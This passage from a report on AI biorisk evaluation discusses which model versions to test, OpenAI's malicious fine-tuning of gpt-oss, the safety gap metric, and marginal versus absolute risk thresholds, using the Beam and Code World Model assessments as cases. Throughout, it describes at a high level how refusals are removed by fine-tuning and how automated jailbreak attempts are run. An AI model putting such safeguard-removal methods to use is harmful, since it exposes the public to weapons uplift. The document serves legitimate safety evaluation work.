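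Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language models, some open-weight and some closed. When asked which tool suited a particular function, many of the models scored around 80%. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic biological project. The models could carry out basic operations with two tools, but few did so reliably, and giving them more biological information didn't consistently help. The closed models often refused to take part, or a filter stopped them.

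These were only the first steps of a design project. Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and didn't check whether the designs would work. Their results are a good reason to test combinations further, but don't show that a novice with a language model could design a weapon.

### Can the strongest models stand in for the rest?

One reply is that a model's abilities in different subjects tend to be correlated, so a model that is poor at mathematics, coding and general science is probably poor at virology too. Testers could then examine only the few strongest models and assume that the others are less dangerous.

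There is good evidence that models which score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten common benchmarks. A single underlying factor, a sort of general ability, accounted for 75% of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

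Those correlations are weaker than they may sound. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other can explain. That share is 31% for 0.56 and 53% for 0.73, so about half or more of the variation remains unexplained. Samples like these also tend to mix very weak models with very strong ones, which makes the ranking look more predictable than it is among the top few. SecureBio's mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor illustrate how uneven comparisons between top models can be.

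The reply works best for general-purpose language models that differ widely in ability. If the five strongest of the 20 scored far below the level of concern, and the other 15 were much weaker on a range of science tests, it would be reasonable not to test the 15 in depth. Ranking the models by their ability in biology would be safer than ranking them by general ability. SecureBio's dashboard has a similar measure, a "Bio Capabilities Index" that combines several tests into a single score.

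Estimating an untested model's risk from its general ability works badly if someone has fine-tuned the model on biological data, because the fine-tuning is meant to make it better at biology than its general ability would predict. The method doesn't work at all for a protein-design model, which has no score on most of the benchmarks used to measure general ability. The strongest model's result also can't set an upper limit on what two models could do together.

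### Is there enough evidence of risk to justify the effort?

A more fundamental objection is that the missing tests may not matter much, because the danger itself is unproven. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that current language models and biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. The team included researchers from Cohere and Mistral, which develop models and have an interest in the answer, but also from MIT, Stanford and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

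They found four studies of whether access to a language model helps people plan a biological attack. The first, with a small number of students, suggested that it might, but had no comparison group using only the internet. The other three had one. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but gave too little detail to tell whether the result was significant.

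Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which someone had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm. The tools need skilled users, and the data for training them is scarce and expensive. Even AlphaFold, the best-known model for predicting protein structures, has proved less useful for some drug-design work than structures measured by experiment. Someone with a dangerous design would also still need the laboratory skills to make it.

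The part about language models is the most dated. Peppin and colleagues were writing about GPT-4 and Claude 3, and said explicitly that their findings did not settle the question for future models. Later evidence is mixed. The radiological uplift found by Gupta and colleagues and Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.1 suggest more risk, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices.

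Their point about practical skill still has support. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a 2026 position paper, argues that AI agents are increasingly good at planning and running automated equipment but still struggle with hands-on laboratory work. It concludes that agents lower the barriers unequally, and that well-funded groups with access to automated facilities are a greater near-term concern than amateurs. If that is right, tests on novices alone will miss some of the users of greatest concern.

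The objection is therefore a fair reason not to assume that every untested model is dangerous, but it does little to justify leaving biological tools untested, and Peppin and colleagues don't use it that way. They recommend paying more attention to models built or trained for biology, and less to general-purpose models as a whole. They also recommend studying every stage of an attack, from the idea to the laboratory and beyond, because a model that helps with one stage may make little difference overall. It is also somewhat circular to take comfort from the lack of evidence about biological tools when only about nine of them have reported a test.

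### Nobody can test everything

The last reply is obviously true. One website has more than 200,000 text-generation models, and even a hundred of them can be combined in thousands of ways, so testers cannot cover everything. For laboratory trials and expert red-teaming, they will have to choose a few models and accept the gaps.

The short automated screen suggested earlier for top-scoring language models could help them choose, and it could also cover fine-tuned versions whose developers advertise scientific ability. Biological tools would need their own screen, and RAND's planned screening may be a starting point. The most plausible combinations could then be given the expensive tests along with the highest-scoring models.

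It would also be worth testing a few random models that the screen ruled out, to see whether it missed any dangerous ones. A random sample can show that dangerous models are fairly uncommon, but not that there are none. If a team tested 30 models and found none dangerous, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of the rest were dangerous. Among 200,000 models, that could still be almost 20,000.

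A team that can test only five models should choose those most likely to be strong in the hazard it is studying, even if that lowers its coverage as measured by use. It should also name the strongest models it left out. "None of the five models we tested gave material uplift, and we did not test these three, which score higher on biology benchmarks" is less impressive than "80% coverage", but the next team can use it to decide which models to test first.

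## Which version of the model is tested

Testers also have to choose which version of a model to test, and the choice can greatly change the results. SecureBio ran its DNA-screening test on versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model. The fully safeguarded versions refused every request, so their results gave no information about the model's ability. The version without biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%.

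### Four versions of one model

| Version | What is different about it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| As served | Nothing: filters, monitoring and trained refusals are all on | What can an ordinary customer get from the product? |
| System-level safeguards off | No filters, but the model still refuses some requests | What can someone get by evading the filters, or by downloading the model and leaving it unaltered? |
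| Helpful-only | No filters, and the model answers without refusing | What can the model do when it cooperates? |
| After further training | The model doesn't refuse, and testers have trained it to be better at the dangerous task | What could a skilled attacker turn the model into? |

Most people who use a closed model use the version as served. The developer still has reasons to test the other versions, including the risks of jailbreaks and theft. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) adds that customers who can fine-tune a closed model may be able to train away its refusals.

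Once a model's weights are public, test results for the version as served apply only to people who keep using the hosted service. An attacker will probably prefer a copy that doesn't refuse, and can download one that someone else has already altered. Tests of the helpful-only and further-trained versions therefore matter most for an open-weight model.

Making a helpful-only version can take some work because developers often train a model to be capable and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier version without refusals. Labels for these versions can also be vague. Bowen and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 without saying how often it refused, and that Meta described some cyber tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused requests. Publishing the refusal rate next to each score would make the labels clearer.

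CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was careful except that it did not test a version without the model's trained refusals, even though CAISI had the weights and could have altered them.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of the model it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and was the first detailed account of a developer using it before a weight release. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which does little to predict what an altered copy would do.

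The team imagined a capable attacker, with expertise in AI, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. It assumed that this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. (An attacker who could would have little need of OpenAI's weights.)

The training was meant to stop the model refusing and to make it as good as possible at biology. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. To improve the model's biology, the team trained it on biology tasks and on using a web browser, which had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. The team used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which are probably better than most attackers could manage. It also trained a separate version for cyberattacks, but that version barely improved.

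OpenAI then gave the biology version four tests:

- ProtocolQA asks the model to find errors in laboratory protocols.
- A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down.
- A set of questions developed with Gryphon Scientific asks for long written answers about biological threats.
- TroubleshootingBench, which was new, asks the model to work out why an experiment went wrong. Scientists with PhDs based it on 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online.

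The choice of version made a large difference on the Gryphon questions. Human experts scored about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned version scored lower than the experts, even though the team had added training data for the skill it tests.

OpenAI compared these scores with those of a helpful-only version of o3, its closed model. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below "High" too. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests.

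OpenAI and SecureBio also ran four of SecureBio's tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, practical problems in virology and highly specialised biological knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. It scored roughly three to five percentage points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open-weight models is uneven, however, because only gpt-oss had received the extra training.

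The team acknowledged that it might have underestimated the worst case, because its training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and its tools were basic. All eight tests were about biology, although OpenAI's risk category covers both chemical and biological weapons and the training included some chemistry questions.

### What METR changed and what remained in doubt

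OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before it ran the final experiments. One of them, METR, read an early draft, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. It removed a reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but it says its conclusions did not change.

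METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. On METR's advice, OpenAI fixed ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and ran every model again. It also used training data aimed at finding errors in protocols and reported separate results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which help readers see how much of a low score is due to refusals. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted only two of the six requests for additional tests.

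METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the expert score. Since a great deal could depend on this one test, METR asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would put a model at "High".

OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement that takes account of test results, likely threats and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. METR counted five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and this one as only partly addressed.

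Outsiders can't check the judgement that o3 was below "High", which weakens the argument for releasing gpt-oss. The published scores show only that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, so the conclusion about gpt-oss depends on that judgement.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a similar doubt. He accepted that gpt-oss was not much better at biology than other open-weight models, but he did not think the tests showed it was below the "High" level. He estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss was at that level and about a 35% chance that o3 was. These are one person's rough estimates, but 25% is high for a release that cannot be reversed. Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to do more good than harm in the long run.

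METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider a group with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the retrained model. An attacker could download that version without paying for the training.

### Who has used the method since

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights. It also recommends that developers consider the full range of versions that others might make, including compressed and merged ones. Few developers have published anything as detailed as OpenAI's study.

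The closest example among language models is Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released with open weights in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities, alongside the company's own safety tests and tests by four outside organisations. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

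The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" for CBRN and cyber tests but gives no scores for them. It doesn't say whether the company also trained these variants to be better at biology, so they could have been closer to a helpful-only version or to one made with OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. The developers of Apertus 1.5 also used altered versions, but described them only as models that no longer refused.

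Researchers have also applied the idea to specialised biological models, most of which have no refusals to remove. Their developers can instead filter out training data that would teach a hazardous skill. This safeguard stays in place when the weights are published, and some developers have cited it as a reason why publishing them is safe. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked well in protein models and mainly affected the intended abilities, but that fine-tuning might undo it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that attackers may be able to recover the harmful capabilities, a weakness that a test of the unaltered model would miss.

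OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected this to put gpt-oss at a disadvantage to o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction. The two models scored about the same on biology tests, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues thought this might be reassuring, because it could mean that an attacker would not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

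### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a simple way to express the difference between versions as a number. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that later tested Inkling for CBRN and cyber risks. Their measure, effective dangerous capability, is meant to capture how well a model gives accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests:

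effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = value without safeguards − value with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on a test of relevant knowledge, such as WMDP. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests it answers. Dombrowski and colleagues measure the two separately because they know of no test that pairs realistic harmful requests with expert answers, and publishing such a test could be dangerous.

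Suppose Alder, the imaginary model, gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 10% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability with safeguards is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. Someone downloads it and removes the refusals, which damages it slightly. It now gets 68% of the questions right but complies with 95% of the requests, so its effective dangerous capability is 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646. The safety gap is 0.646 − 0.07 = 0.576.

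Better safeguards can widen the gap, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the developer did a poor job. If the company halved Alder's compliance to 5% by training it to refuse more often, the value with safeguards would fall to 0.035 and the gap would grow to 0.611. Customers of the hosted service would get less help with a weapon, while anyone with the altered copy would get as much as before. The value without safeguards (0.646) is therefore more useful than the gap for deciding whether to publish the weights.

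Dombrowski and colleagues tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with and without their safeguards. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose with size from about 55% to 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests. After the team removed the safeguards, some models complied with as many as 95%, while accuracy on the WMDP questions hardly changed.

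The safety gap therefore grew with size. At 95% compliance, the smallest Llama model would have an effective dangerous capability of about 0.52 and the largest about 0.81. With safeguards on, all of them stayed below 0.05 except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often to begin with. Testing only the released versions would have made the largest model look about as safe as the smallest. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

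The measure is rough. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing, guesses at random and never refuses would score 0.25. The accuracy figure comes from harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous ones, which would make the result too high. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

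How testers remove the safeguards can also affect the result. Removing them through further training typically lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another method did almost no damage. The multiple-choice scores did not clearly show this difference, so a team that removed the refusals clumsily might not notice the damage and could underestimate what a more careful attacker would get from the model.

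### Publishing results from before and after

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report results from both before and after "mitigation", meaning without and with safeguards. Either result can be misleading alone. A model that refuses everything may be very dangerous once someone removes its refusals, and a model that answers everything may know too little to matter. Together, the results suggest what the developer can safely do:

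| | With safeguards, it refuses reliably | With safeguards, it often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, no dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to host or to publish the weights | May still be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Without safeguards, dangerous capability found** | May be safe to host with secure weights, but not to publish | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

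Four closed models were tested this way with chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied with about 10–15% of dangerous requests, so they were about equally safe by that measure. But o1 got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 55% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. If the highest knowledge score society could accept were 60%, the Claude and Gemini models might be safe even with public weights, while o1 would be suitable only for hosting. The fourth model, GPT-4o, knew about as much as o1 and complied with half of the dangerous requests, so it would have needed stronger safeguards before any release.

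Bowen and colleagues chose the 60% limit only for illustration, and all four models would have been acceptable under an 80% limit. They used just 39 dangerous requests. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated the models' knowledge from questions that rarely trigger a refusal.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' publications in early 2025, few companies reported results for both a version that seldom refused and the product with its safeguards. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only on the version that seldom refused, and for Gemini 1.5, Google reported only on the product with its safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to versions with safeguards. SecureBio's access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra is much closer to what Bowen and colleagues asked for.

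One objection is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe, so if the model can't do anything dangerous, it shouldn't matter whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal results still show whether the safeguards will be good enough for the next model, which is useful for a company that hosts its models. For an open-weight release the objection is largely right, since refusals would be a minor concern if a fine-tuned version showed no dangerous capabilities. But if tests without safeguards did find dangerous capabilities, no refusal rate could make up for that.

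Creating a version that will help with anything is also a security risk, because someone might steal it. Developers can limit the risk by restricting access. OpenAI did not release its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and described the training only in outline. If exact scores would be too sensitive to publish, Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers say whether the model crossed a threshold and give the details to a government body.

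### Cost and who can run the tests

Outsiders depend on the developer for a helpful-only version of a closed model, but they can make one from an open-weight model if they have the hardware. The Safety Gap Toolkit is free, and on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips it can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. A well-equipped university group could do this. But GLM-5.2 is more than twice as large as that limit, and Inkling has 975 billion parameters. At full precision, Inkling needs 16 H200 chips, or eight of the newer B300s, to run. A compressed version needs half as many, but the toolkit could not alter compressed models when Dombrowski and colleagues described it.

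Full malicious fine-tuning is much harder. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars, and a tester would also need specialists to prepare the data. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every model in its comparison. A few government institutes could probably do it occasionally, but the developer is best placed because it already has the staff and equipment. Only the developer can do it before the weights are public, unless it shares them early.

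Many altered copies of models are available to download, so a malicious user can get one without being an expert in AI. Some testers leave out fine-tuning on the grounds that malicious users are unlikely to be experts. That may be true of most of them, but it isn't a good reason to test only the version that refuses.

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from the browsing tool. Testing a helpful-only version with web access might therefore reveal much of the worst case with far less work than full malicious fine-tuning. Every developer of an open-weight model with strong scientific abilities could reasonably run that test before release, and go on to full malicious fine-tuning if the scores came near a capability threshold.

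Relying on helpful-only testing for every model would be risky. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before the study began, so an attacker may have had little left to improve. A model from a developer with less refined training methods could gain much more from fine-tuning, and its helpful-only scores would then understate its risk.

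## What the results are compared with

To decide whether to publish a model's weights, the developer needs a standard for judging the score from testing its worst-case version. One option is an absolute capability threshold, a fixed level of ability that counts as too dangerous regardless of what other models can do. The other is marginal risk, the risk that publishing the weights would add given what is already available.

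Whether a model is judged against an absolute threshold or a marginal standard can change the decision to publish its weights. Suppose a new model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, but anyone can already download two others that are just as capable. An absolute threshold would rule out publishing the weights, while a marginal standard might allow it because the new model adds little to the existing risk.

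Most absolute thresholds also involve a comparison. OpenAI's "High" level requires meaningful help to novices, which implies more help than they would get without the model. Gupta and colleagues measured uplift against public tools such as search engines, open literature and community forums. The disagreement is about whether the baseline should include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, "pre-AI". A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used. A pre-AI baseline is fixed, so it works much like an absolute threshold, but a post-AI baseline moves whenever someone releases a stronger model.

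### Why developers use marginal risk

The main argument for a marginal standard is that the decision to release a model's weights should depend on what the release would change. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, keeping one more model private protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of the benefits of open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts this reasoning for a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but says most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

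Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), points out that catastrophes are rare and that there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Testers can still meaningfully compare two models without knowing how dangerous either one is.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally prefers marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but says developers should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

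Even companies with absolute thresholds often allow themselves to consider how much risk their own models add to the risk from others. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

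### Why critics want a fixed threshold

The basic rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is an absolute threshold. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The threshold is absolute because it applies to the model's own capability to help an attacker, which a rival's release doesn't reduce.

Raman and colleagues argue that fixed thresholds are especially important for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights after release. A closed model drops out of the baseline when its developer withdraws it, but a dangerous open-weight model stays there permanently and can be used to justify the next release. They call this use of earlier open-weight releases "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy." They still think it is useful to compare a model with standard tools such as internet search.

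OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that the company therefore put more emphasis on marginal harm than it had for its earlier releases.

Raman and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety. For a model intended for open release, they suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert level, and they want some thresholds applied without regard to refusals and other guardrails. Özcan and colleagues similarly want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety rather than precedent.

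With this approach, it is hard to decide where the threshold should be and to let others check it. If a company doesn't publish its threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has changed. Every company that Stelling and colleagues reviewed scored less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

### Beam

The American company Reflection AI published the weights of its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a marginal standard, under which a model's risk is "Limited" if the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Red-teamers also covered radiological and nuclear weapons,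 but Reflection gives no rating for either.

For biology, Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, Inkling, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It ran every model three times on each test, using the model's highest reasoning setting.

| Test | Beam | Beam's rank out of 13 | Best score | Human expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% | 33% |
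| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52.0% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 1st | 61.0% | 31% |
| DNA fragment design | 82.1% | 11th | 100% | None given |
| Evading DNA-order screening | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% | None given |

The first four tests consist of questions about biology and laboratory work. In the last two, the model works as an agent, using software tools on ten DNA sequences.

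These rankings support Reflection's conclusion that Beam's capabilities "fall within the existing field". But Beam beat the expert reference on all four sets of questions, and all 13 models beat it on the pathogen test. Ranking eighth among models this capable is not evidence that a model is harmless. Reflection cautions that written answers don't show whether a model could improve someone's laboratory work, and that ten sequences are too few for firm conclusions.

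Beam's results on the screening task also depended on how many attempts counted. Its average score put it 11th, but when Reflection took the best of three attempts for each sequence, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. An attacker could also try several times, but would have to recognise the best attempt.

Reflection also ran a small uplift trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Nobody did laboratory work. A specialist graded the plans against 14 indicators that Reflection developed with Nemesys Insights, the company that worked with Amazon on the study by Gupta and colleagues.

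The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of ten Beam users and eight of ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

The trial can't support that conclusion. Both groups used AI, so the trial didn't measure how well people would do with only a web search. The sample was also very small. None of the ten Beam users wrote a high-scoring plan, but even if about 26% of similar people could write one, a group of ten would include none of them about one time in 20. The result is weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which is the comparison that matters under a marginal standard.

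The evidence on chemistry is thinner. Reflection relied mainly on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. Beam scored 62.4%, and scores across all the models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of "general, publicly available science". WMDP can't establish that, because its creators left out information they considered too sensitive to publish, so the questions don't test for more dangerous knowledge.

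The scoring method may also have lowered the models' scores. Reflection gave each model the question and checked which answer letter it assigned the highest probability, without letting it write out any reasoning. Every model was scored the same way, but the scores are a poor guide to what Beam could do if it wrote out its reasoning first.

Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan to try to get past Beam's refusals with an automated system, which made up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The system obtained harmful help in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. This result is reassuring only about the released version, and Reflection describes no malicious fine-tuning in its biological and chemical assessments.

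### Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), dated May 2026, uses a similar standard for a much smaller model. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and specialises in writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared it with three open-weight models that it chose to represent what was already available, and included these tests:

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human expert reference |
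|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 22% |
| BioLP-Bench (finding mistakes in protocols) | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | Not given |
| WMDP biology | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% | Not given |
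| WMDP chemistry | 64.6% | 76.5% | 65.9% | 73.3% | Not given |

Code World Model came last on five of these six tests and second on BioLP-Bench. Meta also wrote private tests with outside experts, using less harmful organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and the model came last on those too. Meta concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to increase chemical or biological risk, and placed the model within its "moderate" risk threshold.

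Code World Model's case is stronger than Beam's. The model was roughly level with human experts on the first three tests, while Beam was far above the experts. Meta also tried several sets of instructions to get the best performance from its own model. One of the comparison models, gpt-oss, had already been through malicious fine-tuning and an assessment against OpenAI's "High" threshold.

Meta's assessment still has gaps. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, though it plans to try such fine-tuning in future. It describes its tests as focused on biological agents, and only WMDP had a separate chemistry score. The tests covered knowledge and experimental design but not other abilities that might help an attacker.

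### A baseline that rises with each release

Beam and Code World Model were both given what appears to be the same 200-question molecular biology test. Beam scored 48.5%, which would have put it slightly ahead of the best model in Meta's comparison, at 47.4%. It came eighth in Reflection's comparison six months later. Some of that difference is because Meta used three models from 2025 and Reflection used newer ones. The two companies also set up the test differently.

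A simple invented series shows where this can lead. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 points on a test of dangerous biological skills, and each new release may exceed the best open model by 3 points. There is also a fixed limit of 55, which is 15 points above the starting score. Every developer uses its full allowance:

| Release | Score | Rise since the start | Above the previous best | Over the fixed limit? |
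|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 | 46 | 6 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 49 | 9 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 52 | 12 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 55 | 15 | 3 | No, exactly at the limit |
| 6 | 58 | 18 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 61 | 21 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | 64 | 24 | 3 | Yes |

All eight releases pass the marginal test, although the last one scores 24 points above the starting score. The fixed limit would have blocked the sixth. If the developers had kept comparing new models with the original score of 40, their 3-point allowance would have had the same effect as a fixed limit of 43.

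Small increases over existing models can be hard to detect, so a developer could allow them even if it intends to release only models that are no better than existing ones. On the molecular biology test, Meta's margins of error were about 6 percentage points either way. A model that was really 3 points better than its strongest rival could easily look equal to it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned about this pattern, often called the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk could add up to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. The increase can also be sudden. Williams and colleagues note that when companies compare themselves with competitors, the least responsible one can set the standard for everybody. In the invented series, if a developer ignored the rules and published a model scoring 64, others could immediately publish models with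 the same score.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions a similar principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must not be riskier than the best existing ones. This works well for trains because engineers generally make them safer, which tightens the standard over time, but each more capable open-weight model loosens the standard for the next.

### Comparison models that may never have been assessed

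Finding that a model is no more dangerous than others is reassuring only if the others are acceptably safe, and Reflection doesn't say whether they are. Six of its 12 comparison models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the three developers for which the Future of Life Institute found no published CBRN tests in November 2025. Those companies may have tested their newer models since, and Reflection's scores provide some evidence about these models. But the scores only rank the models and don't measure how much any of them could help an attacker.

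CAISI assessed one of the six, GLM-5.2, but in biology it measured only how readily the model answered sensitive questions. Inkling and gpt-oss are better reference points because their developers studied worst-case versions of these models before release.

Comparing each new model with one already released could produce a chain of approvals with no absolute assessment at the start. One company might publish a model without testing it for biological risk. A second company shows that its own model is no better than the first and publishes it, and a third uses the second model as its reference. Even if the third company's tests are excellent, its conclusion still depends on the first company's decision to publish without testing.

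Reflection also considered barriers outside the model, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing laboratory work. Any assessment can reasonably include these barriers, but they would be more persuasive in an argument about how much harm Beam could enable than as an addition to a ranking.

### When testers push one model harder

A comparison can also mislead if testers try harder to bring out one model's abilities than another's. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had underestimated the worst-case capabilities of the other open-weight models because they had not given them the same training or tools. The error was on the cautious side, since it made gpt-oss appear to add more to existing risk than it probably did.

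The opposite error is more worrying, and refusals can cause it by lowering a model's score. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk requests on a biology refusal test, while 10 of the 12 comparison models refused 35.9% or less. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and leaving refusals out raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. The change is small, but Reflection did not count refusals separately on the other three sets of biology questions.

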